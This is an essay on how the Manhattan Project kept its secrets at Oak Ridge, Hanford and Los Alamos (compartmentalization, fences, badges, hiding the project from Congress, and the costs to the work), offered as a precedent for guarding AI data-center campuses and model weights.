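# Manhattan Project security as a precedent for protecting AI campuses

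## What were Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos, and what had to be kept secret?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army Corps of Engineers ran it through its Manhattan District, which General Leslie Groves commanded from September 1942. The district was named after its first headquarters, on Broadway in New York. According to the historian Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Groves liked the name because it revealed so little. Most of the work took place at three sites that the Army built almost from nothing: Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Hanford in Washington State and Los Alamos in New Mexico. On 16 July 1945 the project exploded a device in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test, and the following month the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.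 American officials now cite the project as a model for work on artificial intelligence (AI), so its record in keeping secrets is relevant to guarding the sites where companies train the strongest AI models.

### Two routes to a bomb, three sites

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei, and with enough uranium-235 in one place the reaction grows uncontrollably. But only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain such a reaction. The two are chemically identical, so separating them depends on a difference in weight of a little over one per cent.

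The other route starts from uranium-238. In a nuclear reactor (called a "pile" during the war), neutrons turn a little of it into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium.

Late in 1942 nobody knew which method of producing bomb material would work. DuPont, the chemical company Groves wanted for the plutonium work, thought mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely. The Army funded both uranium and plutonium production. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), the Department of Energy's short history, the project's leaders dropped one method of separating uranium, the centrifuge, in November 1942. They moved two other methods and the plutonium pile towards full-scale plants, largely skipping the pilot stage. President Roosevelt approved the plan on 28 December.

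Oak Ridge made enriched uranium, which has a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium. Its Y-12 plant used giant magnets to bend beams of uranium atoms, and the heavier atoms followed a wider curve than the lighter ones. K-25, a U-shaped building half a mile long, pumped uranium in gas form through porous barriers, which the lighter atoms pass through slightly more easily. A third plant, S-50, used heat. No single plant was expected to make enough bomb-grade uranium in time, so Groves used them in sequence. K-25 and S-50 enriched the uranium slightly, and Y-12 then enriched it to bomb grade.

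Plutonium production went to Hanford because Oak Ridge lacked the room and generating capacity for another huge plant and was uncomfortably close to Knoxville in case a reactor failed. The scientists asked for about 225 square miles, with the reactors and chemical plants at least a mile apart for security. Hanford had far more land than that and was well inland, with cooling water from the Columbia River and power from two large dams. DuPont built three reactors and three chemical plants there, and Hanford shipped the plutonium to Los Alamos.

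Los Alamos, or Project Y, existed to design, assemble and test the bomb. The official history of the site's non-scientific side, *Manhattan District History* (Truslow 1973), says isolation was "perhaps the first requisite" because this was to be the most secret part of the programme. The Army wanted a site with few people within a hundred miles, far from any coast in case of attack, and with enough ground for explosive tests. It chose a boys' boarding school on a mesa, about 16 miles from the nearest town. The government already owned most of the surrounding land, and the mesa had few ways up, so the entrance was easy to control.

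| | Oak Ridge | Hanford | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Enriched uranium | Plutonium | Bomb design, assembly and testing |
| Area | About 90 square miles | About 560 square miles | About 77 square miles |
| Workforce at its height | Almost 22,000 at Y-12 and 12,000 at K-25, besides construction crews | Nearly 50,000 in the construction camp | A couple of thousand contractor employees |
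| Residents | 75,000 at the peak, September 1945 | 12,000 in the permanent town, Richland | About 6,000 |
| Cost to the end of 1945 | $1.19 billion | $390 million | $74 million |

The costs come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which puts the whole project at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. The familiar figure of $2.2 billion includes spending in 1946. Nearly two thirds of the money went to Oak Ridge and about four per cent to Los Alamos. The Hanford figures for residents and workers come from the National Park Service's *About Hanford*, and the population of Los Alamos comes from the National WWII Museum. Soldiers and families account for much of the gap between residents and contractor employees at Los Alamos.

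The Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge Town Site* reports that 61,000 people lived in and around Oak Ridge in the summer of 1945, nearly 45,000 of them in the town itself. The planners had initially planned for 5,000. They built a town because the area had almost no housing and because security officers wanted to keep the workers apart from the general population as far as possible.

People already lived on or used all of this land. About 3,000 people left their homes at Oak Ridge within weeks, and around 1,500 at Hanford had 30 to 90 days to leave. The Army also barred the Yakama, Umatilla, Nez Perce and Wanapum peoples from land at Hanford that they had always used.

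### How many people passed through

Sources give very different totals for the project's workforce because some count the people employed at one time and others count all hires. Contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak, in June 1944. By the end of 1946 they had made about 610,000 hires, a figure Wellerstein read off a chart in a once-secret Army personnel history. He estimates that some 485,000 of those hires came before the end of the war. The estimate is rough because it assumes that contractors replaced about 17 per cent of their workers every month, a rate he chose because it reproduces the known total. People who left and came back may also be counted twice.

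The totals differ because people left. Hanford's construction force turned over at an average of 20 per cent a month, with three resignations for every dismissal. Workers left because of illness, bad conditions or a better job somewhere else. At the Oak Ridge plants, once they were running, the rate was 6.6 per cent. The larger total matters more for secrecy, since a carpenter who quit Hanford after two months took home whatever he had seen there. Los Alamos employed so few people that it hardly shows on the employment chart, which made its secrets easier to keep, at least in principle.

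### Four kinds of secret

The basic physics was public before the project began. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought the news to a conference in Washington the next month. In 1939, refugee physicists in the United States proposed that everyone stop publishing about fission, but their American colleagues at first declined. In 1940, a committee of the National Research Council got most of them to hold back their papers. German scientists therefore began with the same knowledge as everyone else. The Army could still try to hide that the project existed, what it was for, how its plants worked, and how the bomb worked.

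Oak Ridge was hard to hide from anyone who lived nearby. It was the fifth largest town in Tennessee by the end of the war and, on Gosling's figures, the reservation was using one seventh of all the electricity produced in the country. Gawne, writing for the laboratory that still operates there, retells the physicist Arthur Compton's story of a rainy ride from Knoxville, when a fellow passenger looked at his muddy boots and remarked, "Oh, you are from that place." But the Army could keep the sites vague to people farther away. It classified the name "Los Alamos", and staff spoke of Site Y, the Zia Project or Shangri La. It chose the meaningless name "Y-12" to confuse enemy agents.

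The project's purpose was easier to protect, because people could see a factory without learning what it was for. The Army Corps of Engineers' office in Albuquerque surveyed Jemez Springs, a rival site for the bomb laboratory, but its report made no recommendation because nobody in the office knew what the site was for. Many employees learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima. The Army kept the purpose secret through compartmentalization, giving each person only the information needed for their own job.

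Much of the value of the plants' engineering knowledge lay in the mistakes. For a long time nobody could make a good enough barrier for K-25. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets in the first Y-12 unit, and Groves shut the unit down in December 1943. A foreign government that knew which methods had worked, and what had gone wrong with each, could have avoided much of this trouble. The Army kept even the buildings' appearance secret. After a war-bond rally at K-25 in December 1944, Army Intelligence cut the photographic negative in two, released the half showing the crowd and kept the half showing the plant classified until the war ended.

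Some of the secrets of how the bomb worked could be stated in a few words. One was the amount of uranium or plutonium it needed. In July 1943 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, warned that a bomb would take three times the earlier estimates, and Groves soon agreed to a large extension of Y-12. The other main question was how to bring the material together quickly enough. For plutonium the answer was implosion, in which explosives squeeze the metal to set off the nuclear explosion. The project used this design in the Trinity test and the Nagasaki bomb.

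The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the project's existence and purpose, which by then no longer needed to be secret. Knowledge of the plants and the bomb remained valuable to any government that wanted a bomb of its own. The bomb's design was easier to carry away than the plants' designs. To copy K-25, a foreign power would have needed detailed engineering plans for a building that covered nearly 43 acres, whereas one well-placed scientist at Los Alamos, the smallest and cheapest of the three sites, could carry the essentials of the implosion design in his head.

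### What the Army wanted from secrecy

The leaders of the atomic programme handed it to the Army in 1942 partly because they thought the Army could best keep it secret in wartime. According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history by the National Counterintelligence Center, they wanted to keep Germany and Japan from learning of Allied interest in atomic weapons. They hoped this would make both countries less likely to speed up their own atomic work or send spies and saboteurs against the American plants. It would also let the United States use the bomb with the greatest possible surprise, which mattered most militarily.

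The Allies feared a German bomb throughout most of the project. Germany was little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning, but the Allies had no good evidence of that until late 1944. In the meantime, speed came before everything, including security. Groves later recalled that every security decision, down to the clearance of individual employees (official permission to see secret information, given after a background check), had to give way to finishing the bomb: "Speed of accomplishment was paramount." Gosling points out that secrecy also saved time, because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics.

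The stated aims concerned the Axis powers, but the Soviet Union was a US ally against Germany. Project leaders still assumed that sooner or later Germany, Japan "and even the Soviet Union" would learn of the programme and use spies to find out more. But they had built the security system mainly to guard against enemies, and Soviet agents got the implosion design out of Los Alamos.

### The comparison with AI

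AI campuses now invite comparison with these sites. Each consists of one or more very large data centers that companies use to train and run advanced AI models. A spy would look there, and in the company's offices, mainly for model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as a file that anyone with access can copy. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train a strong model, held in documents, code and people's heads. In November 2024, the top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, by which it meant AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental task. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, speaking at Oak Ridge on 28 February 2025, called for a "Manhattan Project 2"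 in AI, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. The White House (2025) used the same comparison that November in the order launching its Genesis Mission for AI in science. By September 2026, Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) described comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons as ubiquitous in government rhetoric. Officials have mostly borrowed the Manhattan Project's urgency and scale. The Commission attached two specific steps to its recommendation, and neither concerns secrecy. They were long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a top priority rating for their supplies.

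## How did so many people work there without knowing what they were making?

Most people at Oak Ridge and Hanford could do their jobs without knowing what the plant was for. A pipefitter can fit a pipe without knowing what will flow through it. The Manhattan District organised its plants, its purchasing and most of its research around that fact, a practice called compartmentalization. The civilian committees that had run uranium research since 1940 imposed it on laboratories before the District existed, and according to the National Counterintelligence Center, the Army extended it to virtually everything the project did.

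### The rules

Under the District's regulations, people could have classified information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as the job required. Neither a clearance nor a high rank was enough, and Groves applied the policy to senior officials, officers and members of Congress as well as to workers. The regulations also required managers to divide employees, as far as possible, into small teams, each on its own phase of the work. Members of one team could not inspect or discuss what another team was doing.

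Groves was this strict because he feared that spies could piece small facts together. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information*, he described assembling published scraps as a prime source of knowledge for every intelligence service. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), he also worried that a stray phrase or place name dropped in conversation might reach a central spy network that could reconstruct the project from many such pieces. No security force can stop a hundred thousand people from ever letting something slip, but the District could make sure that each of them knew little.

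### Plants and suppliers

The District required its contractors to hand out the blueprints for the production plants in pieces so that nobody learned much about the whole. DeWitt Bailey, a millwright (a worker who installs and levels machinery), started at Hanford in January 1944 and described the result in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bill Bailey's Interview*. As he remembered it, only one man was allowed to look at the main blueprints, which stayed in a vault. A foreman with a question went to the vault and came back with a pencil sketch of the part he had asked about.

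Access to the building worked the same way. Some men had clearance for the intake side of a reactor but not the exhaust side. An armed guard halfway up the stairs checked names against a list, and a man admitted one day might be turned away the next. Electricians fed wires through a hole to someone they could not see and never learned who it was. Bailey heard one man ask about an object he was working on, and another told him that he would be out if he asked again. Bailey helped install the control rods in all three Hanford reactors, but he guessed that the plant was for poison gas or nerve gas. He was speaking more than forty years later, but his account matches what the regulations would have produced.

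*Oak Ridge, Tennessee* cites the local historian D. Ray Smith, who told Kiger that people at Oak Ridge could go only to the building they were assigned to. The secrecy started with recruitment. When an Eastman Kodak recruiter approached Bill Wilcox, a young chemist, in 1943, Wilcox asked where he would work and what he would do. The recruiter answered both questions by saying that it was secret.

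Officials went further at Y-12, the plant that separated uranium with magnets. They gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product, and warned them that they were hearing it only because it would help them do their jobs. Presumably the account also satisfied curious workers, so they stopped looking for a better one. The drawback was that security staff could not tell anyone what they were protecting, so they had to ask for silence on faith and out of loyalty to the men at the front.

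Outside firms were harder to control, because the District had thousands of contracts and the firms' staff did not live behind a fence. The District's equipment orders specified that no item could be both manufactured and assembled in the same place. Once the plants were ready to start up, their managers had to split orders for raw materials among several suppliers, since anyone who saw the whole order might have worked out what it was for. Similarly, Kiger reports that three different plants made the parts for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and none of them had the complete design. The District also checked the statements that contractors filed when they registered shares for sale, and the letters asking draft boards to spare key employees.

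The project also used code names for materials, weapons and people. Plutonium became "94", the implosion bomb became Fat Man, and the physicist Arthur Compton became A. H. Comas. Oppenheimer travelled as James Oberhelm. The name "94" would have meant nothing to a railway clerk, but it would have hidden very little from a physicist, because 94 is plutonium's atomic number.

### What three people could have told a spy

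Suppose a foreign agent had recruited a machine operator at Y-12, a manager at a firm that made parts for the plants, and a group leader at Los Alamos.

An operator questioned by a spy could have described her own building, the dials she watched and the hours she worked, but not what went on in the next building. She could have confirmed that the plant was enormous, which many people in Knoxville already knew. If the spy had asked what the plant made, she would have repeated the false explanation she had been given, believing it was true, and so misled the spy.

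The parts manager knew the exact specification, quantity and delivery date of the item he sold, but he would not have seen it assembled with the parts made elsewhere. If his firm sold raw materials, he knew the size of his own order but not the total. His information might have been valuable to an engineer who already had most of a plant's design, but on its own it described only one part, such as a valve.

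The group leader could have explained what the whole project was for, how the bomb would work and which problems were holding it up. But under Groves's rules, even he was not supposed to learn engineering details from Oak Ridge or the delivery dates for the plants' uranium and plutonium, so he could not have said with any confidence how many bombs the United States would have or when.

The agent would therefore have needed reports from many operators and suppliers, and someone to combine them, to learn how to build a plant like Y-12. The rules made spying harder wherever managers could divide the work finely, but they protected much less where a few people had to understand everything.

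Security measures also could not stop outsiders from working out what the project was doing. In January 1945 seven Indian scientists came to the United States on an exchange visit and asked about touring the enrichment plant in Tennessee. Security officers looked for a leak. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, the visitors said they had deduced what was going on, as any technical person could.

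### The exchange between Chicago and Los Alamos

Research was harder to divide than construction. The bomb's designers at Los Alamos depended on measurements by the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Compton directed work on plutonium and the reactors to make it. Groves required a written agreement between each pair of organisations that had to exchange data, listing what they could exchange and how. They needed special permission from Groves or the district engineer to exchange anything else.

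In June 1943 Groves met Compton and Oppenheimer to write the agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos. They decided that the laboratories would exchange only data that would "benefit work at both Chicago and Los Alamos".

- It excluded some subjects altogether, among them production reactors, military weapons and the timetables for various developments.
- It named the people at each laboratory who could take part.
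- It limited them to formal reports, secret letters, and visits or conferences.
- For the most sensitive matters, and for anything doubtful, the only channel was a visit to Chicago by Oppenheimer or a group leader chosen for the purpose.

The three men wrote that the object was "as rapid and effective interchange of information as possible", but Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, thought the proposed rules might be too restrictive for the work. In the following weeks Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller both complained that Los Alamos had too few channels to the other sites. British scientists who had come over in late 1942 thought the Americans had already taken compartmentalization too far for efficient work. They also noticed that it gave their hosts a convenient excuse for telling them nothing.

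### The exception at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer won much looser rules inside Los Alamos. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he insisted on free communication within the laboratory and conceded that this meant tight controls on contact with the outside. Groves had first wanted the scientists in uniform, as officers in a military laboratory. Oppenheimer did not object much to uniforms, but many of the scientists he was recruiting refused to join the Army. Groves gave way on uniforms while reserving the right to impose them later. The site still became a military post.

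Oppenheimer set out the internal rules in a memo of 21 June 1943. Wellerstein reads it as an attempt at a compromise between Groves and the scientists, most of whom wanted total exchange. Anyone could see a document if it would help him work more effectively or keep secrets more easily, a far weaker test than the District's, under which he had to need the document to do his job at all. A group leader could give someone access to particular information, and a division leader could give any cleared person general access with a written recommendation. The library kept a list of who could read which secret documents. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, though he urged everyone to think before speaking.

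Oppenheimer also started a technical colloquium, which soon met every week, where scientists from different divisions heard about one another's problems. Groves complained that the speakers said too much about the project as a whole. Oppenheimer replied that the meetings were good for morale. They compromised by admitting the scientific staff and excluding technicians and other employees. Groves still forbade discussion there of production schedules and of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge.

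Los Alamos staff with white badges could discuss the project freely with one another, but only inside the fence. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who gave the implosion design to the Soviet Union, were both inside it.

### Keeping Congress uninformed

Groves's rule also kept nearly all of Congress from learning what it was paying for. At first the project used money that Congress had already voted for the Army's engineers. An early project memo held by the National Security Archive put the total cost at about $400 million and noted that $85 million had come from the Chief of Engineers' construction funds. By early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year alone, and they decided they would have to tell someone in Congress.

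Roosevelt ordered a briefing for the leaders of both parties. On 18 February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research agency, met House Speaker Sam Rayburn in his office with the majority and minority leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. Stimson explained the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the bomb's likely power, and Marshall explained the bomb's place in the strategy for winning the war. The congressmen promised to steer the money through committee without disclosing its purpose. In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators, Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, with an Army budget officer in Marshall's place. Seven members of Congress now knew about the bomb, and in a way they had passed the District's first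 test, because the project could not get its money without them.

Catie Edmondson, a congressional reporter, told Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that the leaders put $800 million under the heading "expediting production". She read the floor debates on the bill in both houses and found no one who asked what the phrase meant. Officials telephoned one senator an hour before the meeting to invite him and told him not to let even his staff know where he was going. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) quotes the historian Barton Bernstein, who wrote that her article presented long-known facts as discoveries and contained a number of errors. But her account of the briefings agrees with the official history on the main points.

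The Manhattan Project was hidden from elected representatives even though they were unlikely to tell Germany about it. Wellerstein argues that Congress could have stopped the project by cutting its funding or forcing a public debate, whereas German knowledge of the American bomb probably could not have stopped it. Secrecy towards Congress therefore protected the project from politics as much as from spies.

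Secrecy worked less well on Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee who liked to inspect military sites for waste. The War Department had talked him out of visiting Oak Ridge in late 1943. Nobody had briefed him on the project, but he got the essentials right in a letter to Stimson in February 1945. He wrote that, as he understood it, scientists including James Conant of Harvard had sold the President a scheme for "breaking down the atom", and that people were saying "a barrel of it would destroy Berlin". He found the stories fantastic and threatened to oppose the project's funding and air the rumours in public.

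Stimson and John Taber, another Republican on the committee, persuaded Engel to drop his objections on the floor in return for a visit to some of the project's outlying installations. Project leaders concluded that more members would soon be asking. In May 1945, after Roosevelt's death had delayed the trip, Groves and the district engineer took Engel and four other committee members around Oak Ridge for two days. The members came home satisfied with the spending. Harry Truman had also asked questions, as a senator investigating waste, but he accepted Stimson's request to trust him and learned the answer after he became President.

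Supervision within the Army was also light. Groves told an interviewer that he gave Marshall no reports between December 1942 and August 1943, according to a transcript from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He said he would have demanded them in Marshall's place.

### Did compartmentalization delay the bomb?

Many of the scientists thought at the time that compartmentalization was slowing the work. The most specific charge came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the Chicago laboratory who had pressed for secrecy about fission in 1939. After the war he told a congressional committee that compartmentalization had kept those on the project from realising that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said, but "the two two's were in a different compartment".

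The dates are a problem for this claim. By the end of 1942 the Army was committed to full-scale uranium plants, so the failure to see that they were possible must have happened earlier, when civilian committees were in charge. When the government's uranium committee met in April 1940, with Szilard attending, its members already knew that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, according to Smyth's official 1945 report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. They did not know how little of it a bomb would need. In July 1941 British scientists concluded that 25 pounds might be enough, and that a bomb could be feasible in as little as two years. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, had locked the British papers in a safe, according to the encyclopedia entry *S 1 Executive Committee*. American physicists grasped the urgency when Mark Oliphant, a physicist working in Britain, came over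 and told them in person.

In this case, secrecy kept information from the people who needed it, which partly supports Szilard. But the British finished their report in July and Oliphant was in America by the autumn, so the report cannot have sat in the safe for more than a few months. The early effort was also slow for other reasons, including limited funding. The committee's first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000.

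Szilard may instead have meant the years when the Army ran the project. The early memo at the National Security Archive, written when the Army had its New Mexico site and was about to acquire another for manufacturing, estimated that bomb production would start around the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945. The Trinity test took place in July 1945, so the project ran about half a year behind that estimate. Dirt in the Y-12 magnets and the long search for a barrier for K-25 must account for some of the delay. The estimate may already have allowed for slow communication, so this does not show that the rule caused no delay, but an unexpected delay of eighteen months would not fit these dates.

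A simpler check is the construction schedule. Eighteen months before Trinity was January 1944, when Bailey arrived at Hanford and found the first reactor area still a hole in the ground. To have a bomb by then, the United States would have had to start building its plants in about the middle of 1941, before it was at war. Better-informed scientists might have argued for that, but it is unclear whether anyone would have paid for it.

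Szilard was hardly a neutral witness either. Security officers had never fully trusted him, and he was impatient with the project's pace throughout and wrote to Bush in January 1944 to urge faster work on the bomb, according to the Department of Energy's biographical page *Leo Szilard*. His figure doesn't work as a measurement, but his more general point is sound that people can miss a discovery because each of them knows only half of it. Such losses leave few records.

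### Other costs

Edward Condon's resignation is better documented. Condon, a prominent physicist from Westinghouse, was Oppenheimer's associate director at Los Alamos. According to the encyclopedia entry *Edward Condon*, the trigger was Groves's objection to a conversation between Oppenheimer and Compton in Chicago. Condon left on 26 April 1943, according to *Here's your damned organization chart*, an article on the laboratory's early days. He told Oppenheimer that the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". He had been there about a month, so he was predicting trouble, and he left before the June agreement opened a regular channel to Chicago. Still, the project lost a senior physicist to the rule within weeks of the laboratory's opening.

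In September 1945 James Franck, a German-born physicist at Chicago, said that the Army had been unrelenting about secrecy and that "in all honesty, we have to admit that they had to be". He described the "stiff price" as wasted talent and lost time, but did not estimate how much time.

Compartmentalization routinely hampered Los Alamos. Groves kept production schedules and Oak Ridge and Chicago engineering details out of discussion there, though the Department of Energy describes them as vital to the laboratory's work. Designers who do not know when their material will arrive, or in what form, have to base their plans on guesses.

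The best-known safety case comes from the physicist Richard Feynman's lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. The Army had allowed his colleague Emilio Segrè to visit Oak Ridge, where he saw workers moving containers of uranium in solution and learned that they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily, so a much smaller quantity in solution can start a chain reaction. It would not explode like a bomb, but the radiation could kill people nearby. The staff at Oak Ridge did not know this. Oppenheimer sent Feynman with a message that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood the hazard, and the officer in charge agreed to let him explain it. Feynman was speaking some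 thirty years later and liked a good story, so the details deserve some caution. But the hazard follows directly from the secrecy rules, because the people storing the uranium had no obvious need to know the physics of a chain reaction.

### Groves's defence

Groves never conceded that compartmentalization made the project less efficient. He called it "the very heart of security" and wrote that it also made "our people stick to their knitting". He thought scientists who wandered into each other's problems were satisfying their curiosity at the expense of building the weapon. Anyone who believed that something would delay the bomb by even a day had a duty to telephone him directly. That rule would catch a missing shipment but not the kind of failure Szilard described, because nobody inside one compartment could see it.

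His argument is strong for most of the workforce. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stresses that Groves saw the scientists' crucial work as one of many critical components. In an interview for Isenstein (1995), *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, Goldberg, who was writing a biography of Groves, called him a genius at putting large organisations together. Isenstein exaggerates in saying that only Groves and his secretary knew the project's full scope, since Stimson and Bush knew enough to brief Congress on it, but Groves was the one who put the pieces together. Most of those pieces were construction and manufacturing. A fifth of Hanford's construction force left every month, so short, self-contained tasks were probably the only kind worth teaching. Bailey remembered the work there as very well organised.

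Los Alamos doesn't fit easily with Groves's argument that compartmentalization kept people focused on their work. Its scientists talked to one another more freely than anyone else on the project, and they tested an implosion bomb a little over two years after the laboratory took over an empty boys' school. There is little sign that the weekly colloquium distracted them.

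## How did the fences, badges and closed towns work?

Because Oppenheimer let his scientists talk freely among themselves, Los Alamos depended on its fences more than the other sites did. The Army therefore guarded Los Alamos, its smallest site, most heavily. It also controlled letters, telephone calls and travel more closely there than at Oak Ridge or Hanford.

| | Oak Ridge | Hanford | Los Alamos |
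|---|---|---|---|
| Outer boundary | Fenced reservation with seven gates | Construction camp open to outsiders | Fence around the town and laboratory, with two gates |
| Inner boundary | Restricted plant areas | Fenced reactor and separation areas | Fenced Technical Area with three gates |
| Main guard force | Civilians paid through a contractor | Du Pont's own patrol | Military police |
| Guard numbers | 1,000 by late summer 1943 | About 400 in November 1943 | 196 soldiers in April 1943, 486 at the peak |

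### The outer boundary

The Army looked for land it could close off easily. Its planners wanted rivers and ridges around the edge of the Tennessee site and more ridges between the plants. They also wanted cheap land, because they thought tight control required the government to own all of it. The *Manhattan District History*, the internal history Groves commissioned in late 1944, lists these requirements. The Clinch River ran along three sides of the land they chose at Oak Ridge, and contractors were putting up fences and guard towers there by late 1942. The general responsible for defending the southern United States declared the reservation "Total Exclusion Area No. 1" of Tennessee. Nobody could be there without permission from the district engineer, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves.

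The guard force at Oak Ridge began on 1 February 1943 with two people and had 1,000 men by the end of that summer. A company of military police joined it in July 1944. According to the *Manhattan District History*'s volume on the town, everyone over 12 needed a pass, badge or tag to enter, leave or stay. Guards could search any person or car for weapons, explosives and radio transmitters, and they held for investigation anyone they caught with explosives or a transmitter. People could bring in most other forbidden articles if they asked first.

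These rules date from the end of 1946. Guards can hardly have searched many cars during the war, because by early 1944 nearly 25,000 vehicles a day were passing through the seven gates. That averages one every 24 seconds at each gate, day and night, and the traffic came mostly at shift changes, so a guard had time only to look at a pass and wave the car on.

Oak Ridge was closed to strangers, but tens of thousands of its workers lived in unfenced towns elsewhere. In June 1944 nearly half of its employees came to work by private car, mostly from homes outside the reservation. The District also subsidised buses, and by June 1945 about fifty routes brought in workers from as far as 90 miles away. The town had a guest house, and the pass rules provided for visitors.

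Strangers could enter Hanford's construction camp. Sam Campbell, a patrol captain whom Du Pont transferred there from an Oklahoma powder plant in November 1943, called Hanford "an open town" in the Nuclear Museum's *Sam Campbell's Interview*. Buses ran there from Kennewick and Pasco, and many of the passengers had no job at the site. Some came to take money from the workers by running card games and selling watered-down whisky at a dollar a shot. Campbell was speaking in 1986, at 79, and admitted that his memory was hazy in places, but he was clear that the patrol was busiest keeping people from being run over between four and six in the afternoon, when the shifts changed.

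The open camp was probably less of a risk than it looks. It measured two miles by three and housed construction workers, most of whom knew only their own small part of the job. The secrets were in the reactor and separation areas, which Du Pont was still fencing when Campbell arrived.

Los Alamos controlled its outer boundary from Santa Fe, more than thirty miles away by road. New arrivals reported to an office at 109 East Palace, where Dorothy McKibbin, a local woman Oppenheimer had hired, arranged their trip up to the mesa. The physicist Nicholas Metropolis first had instructions to go to room 9 of another building, but no room there had that number. According to the Department of Energy, he used the numbers on the other doors to work out which unmarked one to knock on. A voice asked whether he was expected, and he replied, "I think so." He then learned the address of McKibbin's office.

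Military police guarded the two gates to the reservation around the clock. The Army had expected to patrol the country beyond the fence on horseback, and had up to six mounted posts at a time. The posts proved impractical, and the last one closed in January 1944. The soldiers kept some of the 134 horses for occasional patrols and for riding in their spare time.

### Inside the second fence

A second fence at Los Alamos enclosed the Technical Area, where the laboratories were. It was nine and a half feet high, of woven wire with two strands of barbed wire on top, and 159 floodlights lit the ground around it. The Army also fitted the fence with an alarm that detected vibrations in the wire, sounded a loudspeaker and lit a lamp in front of the sentry. A strong wind set off the alarm as readily as an intruder would, and the guards stopped using it after January 1945 and removed it that May.

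A "Project" pass admitted people to the reservation, and a "Technical" pass admitted them to the inner Technical Area. Everyone in the Technical Area also wore a badge, with one colour for scientists, group leaders and other senior staff and another for clerks, construction workers and junior technical staff. Guards at test sites farther out admitted only people whose names and badge numbers were on that site's own list. At two of those sites, including the range where the scientists test-fired guns, the Army put up solid board fences so that nobody could look in.

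During 1943, while builders were finishing the fence, half of the guards worked inside the Technical Area. After that, according to the Department of Energy's *Military Police*, the soldiers could not enter because they had no clearance, except to escort visitors who also had none. In the summer of 1944 the detachment needed 25 escorts just to follow uncleared workmen around. Keeping the soldiers out limited the number of people who could see secret work, but it also meant that nobody but the scientists watched their work from day to day.

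Patrols searched the offices at night and confiscated about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock up. Oppenheimer and other laboratory officials worried that this would give the Army a reason to take over security inside the laboratory. Only people with passes could enter the building, so a stranger was unlikely to find the papers, but anyone who worked there could have read or copied them without passing another check.

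At Hanford, guards in wooden towers watched the fence around the eastern plutonium separation area. Campbell remembered 225 patrolmen there early in 1945. They had revolvers, with shotguns in the armoury and later machine guns. He also recalled a tank for each area, but was not sure the tanks had been there throughout the war. Du Pont soon replaced the towers with patrol cars on a road inside the fence. Campbell explained that a guard alone in a tower might fall asleep before dawn, and the sound of a supervisor climbing the stairs would wake him before he could be caught. He was sure the patrol had found unauthorised people over the years, but the only case he described was a lost pilot who landed inside the fence by accident and reported to the first-aid station.

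At the end of 1946, Los Alamos had nearly 500 military police for about 10,000 residents, or one for every 20. Oak Ridge had 619 guards and police for 42,465 residents, or one for every 69. The actual gap was smaller, because the Oak Ridge figure leaves out the plants' own security forces. The District put the yearly cost of Oak Ridge's civilian guards and police at $823,818, which covered pay and some supplies.

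### Letters, telephones and travel

Los Alamos introduced general mail censorship in December 1943. By the Army's account, a few letters had been opened by mistake before they reached residents, and a rumour spread that officers were secretly reading everyone's mail. Groves ordered an investigation, which found no secret censorship. But once people were talking about it, the Army decided that open censorship would be sensible, and Oppenheimer approved it. Groves, however, wrote in his memoir that the scientists had asked for censorship, according to McClenahan's *Mail Censorship*. Both accounts may be true, since people who suspected that their letters were being read might well have preferred an open, official system.

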